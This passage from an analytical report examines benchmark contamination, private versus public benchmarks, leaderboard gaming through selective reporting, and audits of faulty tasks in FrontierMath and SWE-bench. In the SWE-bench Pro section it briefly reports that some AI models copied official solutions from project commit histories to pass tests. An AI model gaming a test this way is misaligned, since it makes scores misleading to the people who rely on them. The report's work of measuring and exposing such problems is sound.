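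Godey and colleagues then tested the 8-billion-parameter Garlic models on four benchmarks that were not in the contaminated mix. On CareQA, a test of medical knowledge, the score rose by up to 17 points, from 39.4% to 56.3%. On the other three, no version gained more than 3.5 points.

The model may have improved on CareQA because it learned how to handle multiple-choice exams, in which case its scores on any new exam in that format would be inflated too. It may also have learned medical facts from the leaked tests, which would make part of the gain real knowledge. The experiment can't separate the two. Either way, an investigator who chose CareQA as the fresh test would have cleared a model that had trained on test sets for 100 billion tokens. The other three tests would have given better grounds for suspicion, because the model's gains on the leaked benchmarks hardly carried over to them.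 A good score on a single fresh test is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't trained on test sets, especially if the fresh test resembles the leaked ones.

### Ten years of reuse on ImageNet and Kaggle

Older evidence suggests the opposite. For most of the 2010s, image recognition researchers tuned their models against the same few public tests, although textbooks warned that this would make the tests unreliable. To check, Recht and colleagues rebuilt two of the tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the original image sources and instructions.

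Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. That sounds like massive inflation, but the pattern doesn't fit. If tuning against the test had caused the drop, later models should have lost more, since researchers had had longer to tune them. They lost less. On ImageNet the new accuracy was close to

$$a_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \, a_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%$$

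so each point gained on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. The ranking hardly moved. The best model on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, and AlexNet, the network that had started the boom, stayed in 64th place.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, accuracies returned almost exactly to their old levels. This is a problem for anyone who relies on fresh copies, because a careful team followed the original procedure and still produced a test on which scores were 11 points lower. An 8-point drop on GSM1k would therefore mean little by itself. But the Claude and GPT models showed no drop on the same test, so greater difficulty can't be the whole explanation for the lower scores of Phi and Mistral.

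Kaggle competitions offer a cleaner check because most of them split the test data at random between a public leaderboard and a hidden final test. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and final scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It found little or no inflation, typically less than one point of accuracy even among the top entries. Most of the exceptions had an obvious defect, such as a tiny test set or a non-random split. For example, in one competition on brain recordings, the public and hidden data came from different people.

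In their Kaggle study, Roelofs and colleagues chose not to examine changes in rank, because entries with nearly equal scores will swap places by chance. The claim that reuse leaves rankings intact therefore rests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The Kaggle study supports the claim about scores, with evidence from many more kinds of data.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, offers two reasons why reusing tests did so little harm. Models in the same field make similar predictions, so testing a thousand of them inflates scores much less than testing a thousand unrelated ones. Researchers also tend to publish only clear improvements, which filters out many gains that are due to luck. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) is a little less reassuring about automatic tuning. It reports some overtuning in about 40% of tuning runs, meaning that the search settled on an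 option that looked better on the reused data but did worse on new data.

### Why the result may not carry over to models trained on web text

Kaggle's entrants got the test questions without the answers, and each submission returned only a score, which reveals very little about thousands of answers. ImageNet's researchers had more access, but they trained on a separate set of images and used the test to choose between models. A language model trained on a web page that contains a benchmark question and its solution is exposed to the whole answer. Recht and colleagues mention training on the test as the extreme case of adapting to it. Their data come from milder cases, and the cheating BART models are examples of the extreme case.

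Many developers use a classifier to keep only high-quality web pages, which can make contamination worse. Godey and colleagues found that such classifiers tend to score leaked benchmark questions very highly, so these questions are more likely than ordinary pages to end up in the training data, a problem ImageNet did not have.

The stable rankings are probably the finding least likely to transfer to language models. Image models mostly learned from the same training images, so flaws in the test affected them all in much the same way. Language models learn from different collections of text, which developers clean with varying care. In the GSM1k study, scores were inflated for some model families but not others, which can put a worse model above a better one.

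The older work is still relevant because it shows that choosing models by their test scores, which developers of language models also do, does less damage than theory had suggested. The frontier models' results on GSM1k are also encouraging for public tests, at least for easy ones. The evidence is poor for hard tasks and current models, because the large gaps on coding benchmarks reflect both inflation and difficulty, and no score has been published for the held-out set that could separate the two.

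The best-controlled estimate for ordinary development is still the 2024 one, which put the inflation at 0 to 8 points depending on the model. An employer deciding whether AI can handle invoices at all could tolerate an error of that size, but it matters much more for rankings. If the AutomationBench tasks had been public, a small difference in what the two developers' crawlers had collected could have erased Astra's 1.8-point lead over Grok 4.6.

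## Whether secrecy is the only defence, and how long it lasts

Some supporters of hidden tests believe that nothing else can prevent contamination. The strongest version of this claim is in the description of an ICLR 2026 discussion session, which says that if a model has never seen a benchmark, "contamination becomes impossible by design". That is true almost by definition, but a commercial model runs on its developer's servers, which receive every task during the first test. The description also calls for controlled conditions and continual refreshing, so it doesn't rely on secrecy alone.

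### The case for secrecy

The rule that a test counts as leaked once anyone puts it online or sends it to a model comes from long experience with competitions. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tested had learned the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets in detail. They argue that good intentions cannot keep a published test out of training data, and they don't accuse developers of cheating.

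However, the rule is too broad to support the case for private benchmarks, because it also disqualifies any private benchmark that has already been used to score even one commercial model, including AutomationBench.

Economists have another argument for secrecy, which doesn't depend on leaks. In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service should not know which part of the syllabus the examiners would pick, so that they would have to study all of it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models this idea mathematically, using an employer who pays a worker for two tasks. Truong and colleagues apply it to benchmarks. In their version, the employer is a benchmark's owner, who might want AI models to be good at both coding and writing, and the worker is a developer who wants a high score.

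The developer finds one of the two skills cheaper to improve, and only the developer knows which. If it is the first, the cost of putting effort $e_1$ into the first skill and $e_2$ into the second is

$$c(e_1, e_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + \lambda e_2)^2, \qquad \lambda \geq 1$$

so a unit of effort on the second skill weighs $\lambda$ times as much. The owner wants balance and gets a benefit of

$$\frac{\delta \, e_{\min} + e_{\max}}{\delta + 1}, \qquad \delta \geq 1$$

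where $e_{\min}$ is the smaller of the two efforts. The larger $\delta$ is, the more the neglected skill matters.

If the owner announces that both skills count equally, the developer puts all its effort into the one it finds easier to improve. The owner could give the harder skill more weight, but doesn't know which skill that is. Letting the developer choose between two weightings doesn't help, because it will choose the one that favours the skill it finds easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that if $\lambda$ is greater than 1, no menu of announced linear schemes gets both types of developer to work on both skills.

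Now suppose the owner announces that a coin toss, held after the work is done, will decide the weights. One skill will earn 10 points per unit of effort and the other 2. A developer that puts ten units into coding gets either 100 points or 20. If it puts five units into each skill, it gets 60 points whatever the coin shows. Both strategies average 60, so a developer that doesn't mind risk will still specialise, but one that dislikes risk will accept a somewhat higher cost to guarantee 60.

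Secrecy works only under certain conditions. Ederer and colleagues show that an open scheme is better if the worker has no private information about their costs, if the worker is too tolerant of risk, or if the owner has little need for balance between the tasks. A worker who dislikes risk also wants higher pay under a secret scheme. The secret scheme is clearly better only in narrower cases, such as when the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other.

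The restriction to linear pay matters even more for benchmarks. Ederer and colleagues concede that if the employer could use any pay formula, some publicly known one would achieve the same result for less money. They set such formulas aside as too complicated to write into a contract. But a benchmark index could score each model by its weakest result, which would reward balance without hiding anything.

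The theory also concerns hidden scoring weights, while the dispute about private benchmarks is mostly about hidden tasks. It supports keeping developers unsure which of several known skills will count, but it does not cover memorised answers. A large AI company may not be averse to risk on a leaderboard, especially if it can try again.

Truong and colleagues conclude that most models of this kind favour some secrecy, but they review two that point the other way. In one, by Ghalme and colleagues, hiding a decision rule makes it less accurate, particularly when its maker misjudges what the other side believes about it. In the other, by Bechavod and colleagues, people pool their results to work out a hidden rule, and groups with better information gain more. Developers could likewise compare their scores to infer what a fixed private test contains.

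A simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) shows another way secrecy can backfire. Making all 13 simulated benchmarks private reduced score distortion on some more than others, and increased it on three because the hidden tests weighted abilities somewhat differently from the public ones. When the weights were the same, no benchmark consistently got worse. The simulation does not show whether any real benchmark has this mismatch, but a benchmark's owner can check by comparing the public and hidden tasks.

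### Markers, encryption and withheld answers

The easiest alternative to secrecy is for the benchmark's maker to put a long random code, called a canary string, in every file. Developers can drop any document that contains the code from their training data. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on one of the files. But filtering needs the developer's cooperation, and anyone who copies a question into a forum post will probably leave out the code.

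*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate when they act, puts a canary in both its public and its hidden part. It also attaches a content hash to each item, a short fingerprint computed from the item's text. The hash changes if anyone alters the text, which helps people detect tampering, but it doesn't keep a model from learning the item. The paper claims only protection against contamination, and only for entries that the team can rerun.

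Encryption gives stronger protection because web crawlers can't read the files. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, gives its questions only to users who accept its terms. Its harness stores the answers encrypted and decrypts them only in memory. Users must also choose a grading model that runs on their own machines or whose provider guarantees not to train on what it receives. This prevents leaks through the grading model, though a provider's guarantee still rests on trust.

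Encrypting a benchmark takes modest effort, and outsiders can still rerun the test. But anyone who can run the harness can also extract the answers, so encryption prevents accidental contamination better than it prevents cheating. The QuArch team evidently agrees, since it keeps a separate hidden set and requires models to be tested on it before they can enter the leaderboard.

A maker can also publish the questions and keep the answers secret. Outsiders must then trust the maker's marking, unless the maker can prove it correct. *EnigmaForge* (2026) describes P4Bench as doing this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In a typical design, the maker first publishes a code that locks in the answer key, then proves that a model's score follows from that key. The maker then can't change the key or miscount undetected, but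 the proof doesn't show that the answers in the key are right. As with CritPt, a developer can also still train on its own solutions to the public questions.

### Fresh questions and future answers

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench use questions that are newer than the model. LiveBench draws on sources such as recent news and research papers, and it keeps its newest questions private. Unlike with a permanently secret benchmark, outsiders can eventually examine the questions the models were given, because the makers can release the old ones.

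Testing a model on questions newer than its training cutoff relies on the stated cutoff being accurate. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, object that outsiders can't tell whether a developer kept training a model after that date. Sculley and colleagues set a stricter rule, under which questions built from public web pages are suspect even if the pages are only days old. An agent with web access may not need to have trained on a page, since it can look the page up during the test.

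Renewal also makes scores hard to compare over time. If a model scores 60% in March and its successor scores 65% on new questions in June, the June questions may have been easier. The SWE-bench repeat with recent problems had the same difficulty, so nobody could say how much of its 24-point gap was inflation. An organiser can rerun older models on each new set if their developers still offer them. Renewing the questions and rerunning the models costs money every month, and many fields have no steady supply of new questions with reliable answers.

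A better method is to ask questions that nobody can answer yet. CAFA 5, a Kaggle competition, gave entrants the sequences of proteins whose functions no laboratory had established. According to Sculley and colleagues, 1,625 teams submitted predictions. Months later, the organisers scored the predictions against the functions that biologists had published in the meantime. No model could have memorised the answers, even though the questions were public.

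Benchmarks that ask models to predict future events are the clearest counterexample to the claim that only secrecy works. They can include commercial models, because the developer can safely see the questions as long as the organisers have each prediction on file before the answer appears. Afterwards the organisers can publish everything, so that anyone can recompute the scores. By contrast, the Konwinski Prize tests frozen models on software problems that arise after entrants submit, so the organisers need the model itself. A company that sells access to its model is unlikely to hand it over.

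The drawback is that testers depend on later research or events for the answers. Biologists don't choose proteins at random, so the ones they study may be unusually easy or important. If a result takes several months to arrive, the developer may already have replaced the model. The method also can't test most office work, because whoever writes a task about a misfiled invoice already knows the solution.

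### Detecting contamination

If contamination can't be prevented, perhaps it can be measured. The GSM1k team's check, which looked at how probable each model found the old questions, was only weakly related to the inflation of its score. A more rigorous test, by Oren and colleagues (2023), uses the order of the questions in the published file. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer that order, so its chance of ranking the order first among 99 random shuffles is

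$$\frac{1}{99 + 1} = 1\%$$

If a model does rank it first, chance is an unlikely explanation. Oren and colleagues audited five publicly available models this way and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

The test controls the rate of false alarms, which few other methods do. However, it needs the probabilities that a model assigns to text, and many commercial interfaces don't provide them. It also misses models that learned the questions in shuffled or reworded form, so a negative result doesn't prove that a developer's model wasn't trained on them.

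Comparing scores on public and hidden tasks works with any model, but it can wrongly indicate contamination, as FACTS Grounding would have for Claude 3.5 Haiku, or miss it, as CareQA would have for Garlic. Even a correct detection doesn't show what the model would have scored without contamination, so the reader still has no usable score.

### Formats that memorising doesn't help with

Musawi and Lu propose tests for which a leak gives no advantage. They want new items to take almost no effort to make, stay equally hard and keep testing the same ability. Their example is the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "ab" into "bc". A program can produce unlimited new items and their answers.

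They tested six models, using 25 texts in English and 25 made of nonsense words. GPT-4o was the only one they tested that had much success. Its accuracy in December 2024, with a plain request to encode or decode a text, was:

| Shift | English words (%) | Nonsense words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82 | 16 |
| 6 | 40 | 20 |
| 9 | 34 | 18 |

The same rule solves all of these, but examples with a shift of 3 are more common on the web than examples with a shift of 6 or 9. Musawi and Lu attribute the model's better results with a shift of 3 to contamination. The comparison between shifts supports this explanation because the English texts were the same. The comparison between English and nonsense is weaker evidence, because a reader can legitimately guess the rest of an English word after decoding most of it. These are old models, and their scores are not evidence about current ones. The design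 is still useful because it used test items that anyone can read to expose reliance on familiar examples.

*EnigmaForge* applies the idea to a richer task. Its generator uses a random seed to produce a story that contains an unstated problem, with proof that the problem has only one solution. No particular story needs to stay secret, because the generator can always make another.

Developers can also run the generators behind such tests. Training on a million Caesar ciphers would surely raise a model's score on new ones, but the improvement, though real, would be limited to Caesar ciphers. Public generators stop a model from memorising answers but make it easy to practise the format. They also suit puzzles better than work. For instance, nobody has a program that can generate an endless supply of realistic company codebases, each with a different fault and a verified repair.

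No single alternative does everything that secrecy does. For forecasts and scientific questions still under investigation, using questions whose answers are not yet known is better than secrecy, because the answers cannot leak and the public can check the test in full. For puzzles, generating new tasks works almost as well as secrecy. Realistic tasks with known answers are harder to protect, and most claims about what AI can do at work depend on them. Replacing old tasks with new ones helps, but the newest tasks still have to stay hidden until the test.

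### How a hidden test wears out

A private benchmark becomes harder to keep secret as it is used, first because its tasks must be sent through the model's interface. If prompts are logged, one careless run can expose the whole test. Many developers let customers turn off prompt logging, but Sculley and colleagues point out that the benchmark's owner then has to trust the developer not to change this policy and every researcher who handles the tasks to apply the right settings each time.

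Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows how much material a developer can collect this way. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers who serve their own models receive every prompt sent to those models. The team collected 5.9% of the prompts when it entered one model and 19.4% when it entered three variants.

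Training on such prompts can raise a model's benchmark score. The team trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. This shows that a company that trained on logged benchmark tasks could make large gains on that test without a matching gain in general ability, though it doesn't prove that any company does so.

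Hidden tests can also leak even when no one sends them to a model. Sculley and colleagues recall a Kaggle contest about signals from space in which the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct answers, so entrants could work out the answers from the timestamps. In a contest on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the hidden test data. Both contests had competent organisers and thousands of entrants looking for mistakes. A private benchmark with a single owner may have similar faults that nobody has noticed.

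Truong and colleagues recommend continually replacing the hidden questions. Burkert and colleagues don't yet do this for M-GATE, and they list the resulting exposure among its limitations. Replacement is expensive when experts must write each item, and it brings back the problem of comparing scores from different question sets.

### What a score gives away

Even if no question leaks, an entrant can learn about the answers from the scores. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and an entrant can see the questions but not the answers. The entrant fills in 100 sheets by tossing a coin and learns the exact score of each. The entrant then reverses all the answers on every sheet that scored below 50, and fills in a final sheet with the majority answer to each question. That sheet will score about 79% on average, even if the entrant knows nothing about the subject.

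This works because each score gives a little information about which answers are right, and the majority vote combines that information. With $k$ sheets and $n$ questions, the inflation grows roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$ as long as $k$ is small compared with $n$. An entrant who only picked the best of the 100 coin-toss sheets would get about 62%, and this inflation grows only as $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$. A developer that can't see a private benchmark's questions can only pick its best submission, but one that has logged the questions can inflate its score much more.

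Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence in *The Ladder* (2015). Their leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set margin, and it rounds the score it shows. Otherwise it repeats the old best. An entrant who submits random sheets therefore learns almost nothing from most of them. Blum and Hardt proved that with high probability the error in the best score shown stays below

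$$C \left( \frac{\ln(kn)}{n} \right)^{1/3}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm, so thousands of extra attempts do little damage. But the guarantee is loose for small tests. For 27 submissions and 100 questions, the expression without its constant already comes to 0.43, or 43 points. Cutting the error in half takes roughly eight times as many questions.

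The reusable holdout of Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2015) allows more kinds of question. An analyst has some data of their own and wants to check findings against hidden data. A program compares the two results. If they nearly agree, it returns the analyst's own figure, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the hidden result with some random noise and charges the analyst one unit of a fixed budget $B$. To keep errors below $\tau$ over $m$ questions, the hidden set needs a size of about

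$$n \gtrsim \frac{\sqrt{B}\,\ln m}{\tau^2}$$

up to constants and smaller logarithmic terms. The analyst can ask an enormous number of questions, but can be caught overfitting only a limited number of times before the owner needs new data.

These results describe the worst case, an entrant who tries to extract the answers. Ordinary entrants do far less harm. The meta-analysis of 120 Kaggle competitions found typical inflation of under one point. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks and a few large companies as entrants may be less safe than those competitions, because its scores are noisier and a high score is worth more money.

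### Reporting only the best of many attempts

A developer can profit from noise without any clever attack. Suppose it builds 27 variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and runs them all on a hidden test of 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of 27 scores lies on average about two standard errors above the truth. The developer publishes a score of 60% and doesn't mention the other 26. The tasks are still secret and the score is accurate, so an auditor who reruns the winning variant on the same tasks will confirm it. On a new set of tasks, the variant would fall back to about 50%.

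The most doubtful assumption here is that the errors are independent. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, and if their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.75, it would be 5 points instead of 10. A larger test also reduces the inflation. With AutomationBench's 657 tasks and independent errors, it would be about 4 points. That is still more than twice Astra's lead over Grok 4.6, though there is no sign that either developer chose its entry this way.

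Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. Google had 10 between January and March. Academic laboratories had none, and the team believes that only some companies knew private testing was available. A company could test many variants, publish the score of one and withdraw the rest.

How much Meta gained from this is unknown, because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' scores. The variants probably also differed in quality, in which case choosing the highest-scoring one partly meant choosing a better model. Only the part of the chosen variant's lead that was due to luck counts as inflation.

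To measure the luck, the team secretly entered two identical copies of its own model, Aya-Vision-8B. One was rated 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference is ordinary noise, which a developer exploits by publishing the higher rating. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Several members of the team disclose that they worked for Cohere, a company that competes on the Arena and felt disadvantaged by it. The result for the identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but it comes from a single pair.

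The same thing can happen on any private benchmark that offers tests before release. M-GATE, for example, lets developers arrange a test of an unreleased model. If a developer is allowed to test several candidates and withhold the poor results, keeping the test sentences secret does not prevent selective reporting.

Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. In the 100-task example, a total limit of three variants would reduce the expected inflation from 10 points to about 4. A limit of three at a time is weaker, since a developer could test three new variants each week.

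Publishing every score conflicts with the Ladder, which protects the test by showing as few scores as possible. An owner could reconcile the two by withholding most scores while developers can still adjust their models, then publishing them all when it retires the tasks. Until then, it could at least state how many variants each developer has tested, so readers could estimate how much of a narrow lead might be luck.

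### How long private benchmarks stay useful

There is little direct evidence on how long private benchmarks last. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which the leading models score so close together, near the highest level reached, that the test can no longer rank them. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and the fifth-best model by its standard error to get a ratio $R$, then computed an index

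$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

that approaches 1 as the leaders become indistinguishable. Nearly half of the benchmarks showed saturation, and older ones showed more of it. Private benchmarks did not hold out longer than public ones of similar age.

However, only four of the 60 were private, which is far too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. Saturation also differs from contamination. A test that has never leaked still saturates once the leading models can do its tasks, and a leaked test may still separate models if some of them learned more from the leak than others. To find out whether secrecy still works, an owner should look for signs of contamination, such as models doing better on the old hidden tasks than on new ones of equal difficulty.

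## Audits of errors and bias in benchmark tasks

A private benchmark that never leaks can still give misleading scores, because its answer key may contain mistakes or its grading program may reject correct work. Critics of private benchmarks expect such faults to last longer when outsiders can't inspect the tasks. Since 2025, audits of several well-known benchmarks have produced some evidence on this, mostly from public benchmarks.

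### Errors in FrontierMath

The main evidence from a private benchmark comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems made by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 and later expanded it to 350 problems, of which only 12 were public. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 300 problems, and Tier 4, added in July 2025, contains 50 harder ones.

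Epoch AI's first repairs to FrontierMath were small. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. The grader for one had been rejecting correct answers from five entries, all versions of GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. The other problem was misstated. Epoch AI also corrected a misstated public problem, which several models had solved as printed.

A much larger review followed. On May 11, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version came out on June 12, when the main set was 19 months old and Tier 4 was 11 months old. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The errors were "small but critical", according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch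 Brief* (2026). All models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed similar.

Very few people could have found these errors earlier. Epoch AI had the whole set, the contributing mathematicians knew their own problems, and OpenAI, which had commissioned the 300 core problems, held most of the solutions. Everyone else has to trust Epoch AI on the 42% figure and the quality of the repairs, and the figure is believable mainly because it reflects badly on Epoch AI.

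### Errors in public coding tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repair tasks from public software projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, after three experts had separately reviewed each of 1,699 problems. Eighteen months later the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

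In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. For example, one task asked for support for type hints in a diagram tool, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution failed if it used another name. In 26 others, the tests checked features that the description omitted. One description mentioned a single bug in a mathematics library, although the tests covered three. The remaining seven had miscellaneous faults.

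OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests can cause such failures, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because the engineers didn't review the other 362. Even that minimum is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, reported in its *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "flawed".

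OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of certain fixes, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning shows that the parameter came from training data about a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months.

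OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. A day later, an outsider who had used Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen tasks posted *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the discussion site LessWrong. Many of the tests barely checked the required feature. One task was to let users register without an email address, but both tests supplied an address. In another task, the tests wrongly required the operator "is not one of" to return false for the number 3 and a list that doesn't contain 3. A commenter who later audited the whole set judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable and reported this to the benchmark's maintainers, but got no reply.

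OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. After AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Software engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks.

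VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that Datacurve, the maker of a competing benchmark, judged the verdicts wrong in about one third of the attempts it reviewed. This is a share of attempts, so it is not a second estimate of the share of broken tasks.

### How a broken task moves a score

Whether a broken task raises or lowers a score depends on how often models pass it. Let $b$ be the share of broken tasks, $a$ a model's pass rate on the sound ones and $q$ its pass rate on the broken ones. Its score is

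$$s = (1-b)\,a + b\,q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s - a = b\,(q - a)$$

If the tests reject correct work, $q$ is close to zero and the score is too low. If the tests are lenient, or the model has memorized the official solution, $q$ can exceed $a$, which would make the score too high.

The FrontierMath revision looks like the first case. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3. If every fault had made a right answer count as wrong, a model with that accuracy on sound problems would have scored only $0.58 \times 0.87$, or about 50%, before the correction. Such faults would cut every model's score by the same proportion and so would not change the ranking, which is consistent with what Epoch AI reported.

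This explanation can't account for SWE-bench Pro, where frontier models had reached 80.3% on the public tasks. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 65.9 points, so the best model must have passed at least 42% of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, since the engineers most often named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. But even if the model passed all of those, at least 5 points came from tasks that an honest attempt should have failed, or 3.6 points using the agents' lower counts.

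The models may have guessed well, or the reviewers may have been too strict. Some models may also have known the official solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the public record of changes to their code.

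Faults in a benchmark damage a ranking most when they help some models more than others. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) describes how Vendrow and colleagues cleaned GSM8k, a 2021 set of arithmetic problems, and released the result as GSM8k-Platinum in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original test, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the cleaned version.

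Llama did worse than Claude on the corrected test but tied with it on the original, so it must have got credit for more of the bad questions, unless the corrected wording happened to be harder for it. It may have memorised the published answers, including the wrong ones, and it may also have read ambiguous questions the way their writers did. Four years after the original test was published, the two models tied on it despite a clear difference in how reliably they did simple arithmetic.

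### Whether secrecy kept the errors hidden

| Benchmark | Who audited it | Age at the audit | Faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, mostly private | Its maker, Epoch AI | 19 months (Tier 4: 11) | 147 of 350 (42%) |
| SWE-bench Verified, public | Its maker, OpenAI | 18 months | 82 of 138 often-failed tasks; at least 16.4% of all 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | An outsider, OpenAI | At least 8 months | 200 to 249 of 731 (27.4–34.1%) |

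The private benchmark has the highest share of faulty tasks, but we can't conclude from one private benchmark that secrecy was the cause. A hard mathematics problem with a single stored answer can be faulty in different ways from a software test, and "broken" may be a stricter label than "has an error". The auditors also searched in different ways. OpenAI would probably have found more faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified if it had reviewed all 500 as thoroughly as it reviewed the 138.

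Openness did not get rid of errors quickly either. Anyone could download SWE-bench Verified, but its faults remained for a year and a half, and those in GSM8k lasted longer.

Openness let outsiders find faults and prove them. A reader can look up the task about the number 3 and confirm in a minute that its test is wrong, without trusting whoever posted the complaint. Such checks matter because auditors often have interests of their own. OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, and Datacurve gains if people abandon SWE-bench Pro. Access to the questions in Humanity's Last Exam also let outside researchers release a version that separates the questions they confirmed from those they corrected and those whose validity they couldn't settle.

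The hidden parts of SWE-bench Pro, which resemble the public part, would make a better comparison here too. OpenAI's audit didn't cover them, and outsiders can't repeat it on them. If 30% of the hidden tasks are also broken, about 257 of the 858 held-out tasks and 83 of the 276 commercial ones are faulty. These unknown faults might also explain some of the gap between GPT-5's scores on public and commercial tasks.

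The owner could audit the private part without much work. One person, using a language model and a random sample of 100 tasks, noticed that something was badly wrong with the public part. Cruz and Aji propose going further by publishing everything after a sealed test, including the tasks and the scoring code. That would come too late to prevent a wrong score, but outsiders could still correct it.

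### When the evaluator also sells training data

A benchmark with no faulty tasks can still favour some models through the people who judge the answers. Many companies that test models also sell training data, for which their staff write example answers. If the same staff later compare models, they may prefer the one trained on their answers.

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, simulated this with two imaginary data companies. GPT-4o played the staff of one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the staff of the other. The two models had almost equal ratings on Chatbot Arena, so neither company should have had much better experts. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same small Mistral model on each set. Both copies then answered 805 new queries, and both companies judged every pair of answers:

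| Judge | Prefers the copy trained by GPT-4o | Prefers the copy trained by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

(The rows add up to 803, so two queries are missing.)

The choice of judge affects the ratings. The two copies have nearly equal Elo ratings (chess-style scores) under GPT-4o, at 1003 and 996, but are 81 points apart under Claude. Chance in the choice of queries is unlikely to explain this difference, because the judges' preferences differ by 11.6 percentage points, with a standard error of at most about 2.5.

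Bansal and Maini then calculate how much each judge favours its own pupil. They take the votes the pupil got from its teacher, subtract those it got from the other judge, and divide by the sum of the two:

$$\text{GPT-4o: } \frac{407-314}{407+314} = \frac{93}{721} \approx 12.9\% \qquad \text{Claude: } \frac{489-396}{489+396} = \frac{93}{885} \approx 10.5\%$$

They conclude that both judges are biased towards their own pupils and that the biases may differ in size because the judges evaluate differently. But the numerator must be 93 in both cases because each judge cast 803 votes. If GPT-4o gives its pupil 93 more votes than Claude does, Claude must give its own pupil 93 more than GPT-4o does. The two percentages are this same number divided by different totals, and GPT-4o's is larger only because its pupil received fewer votes overall.

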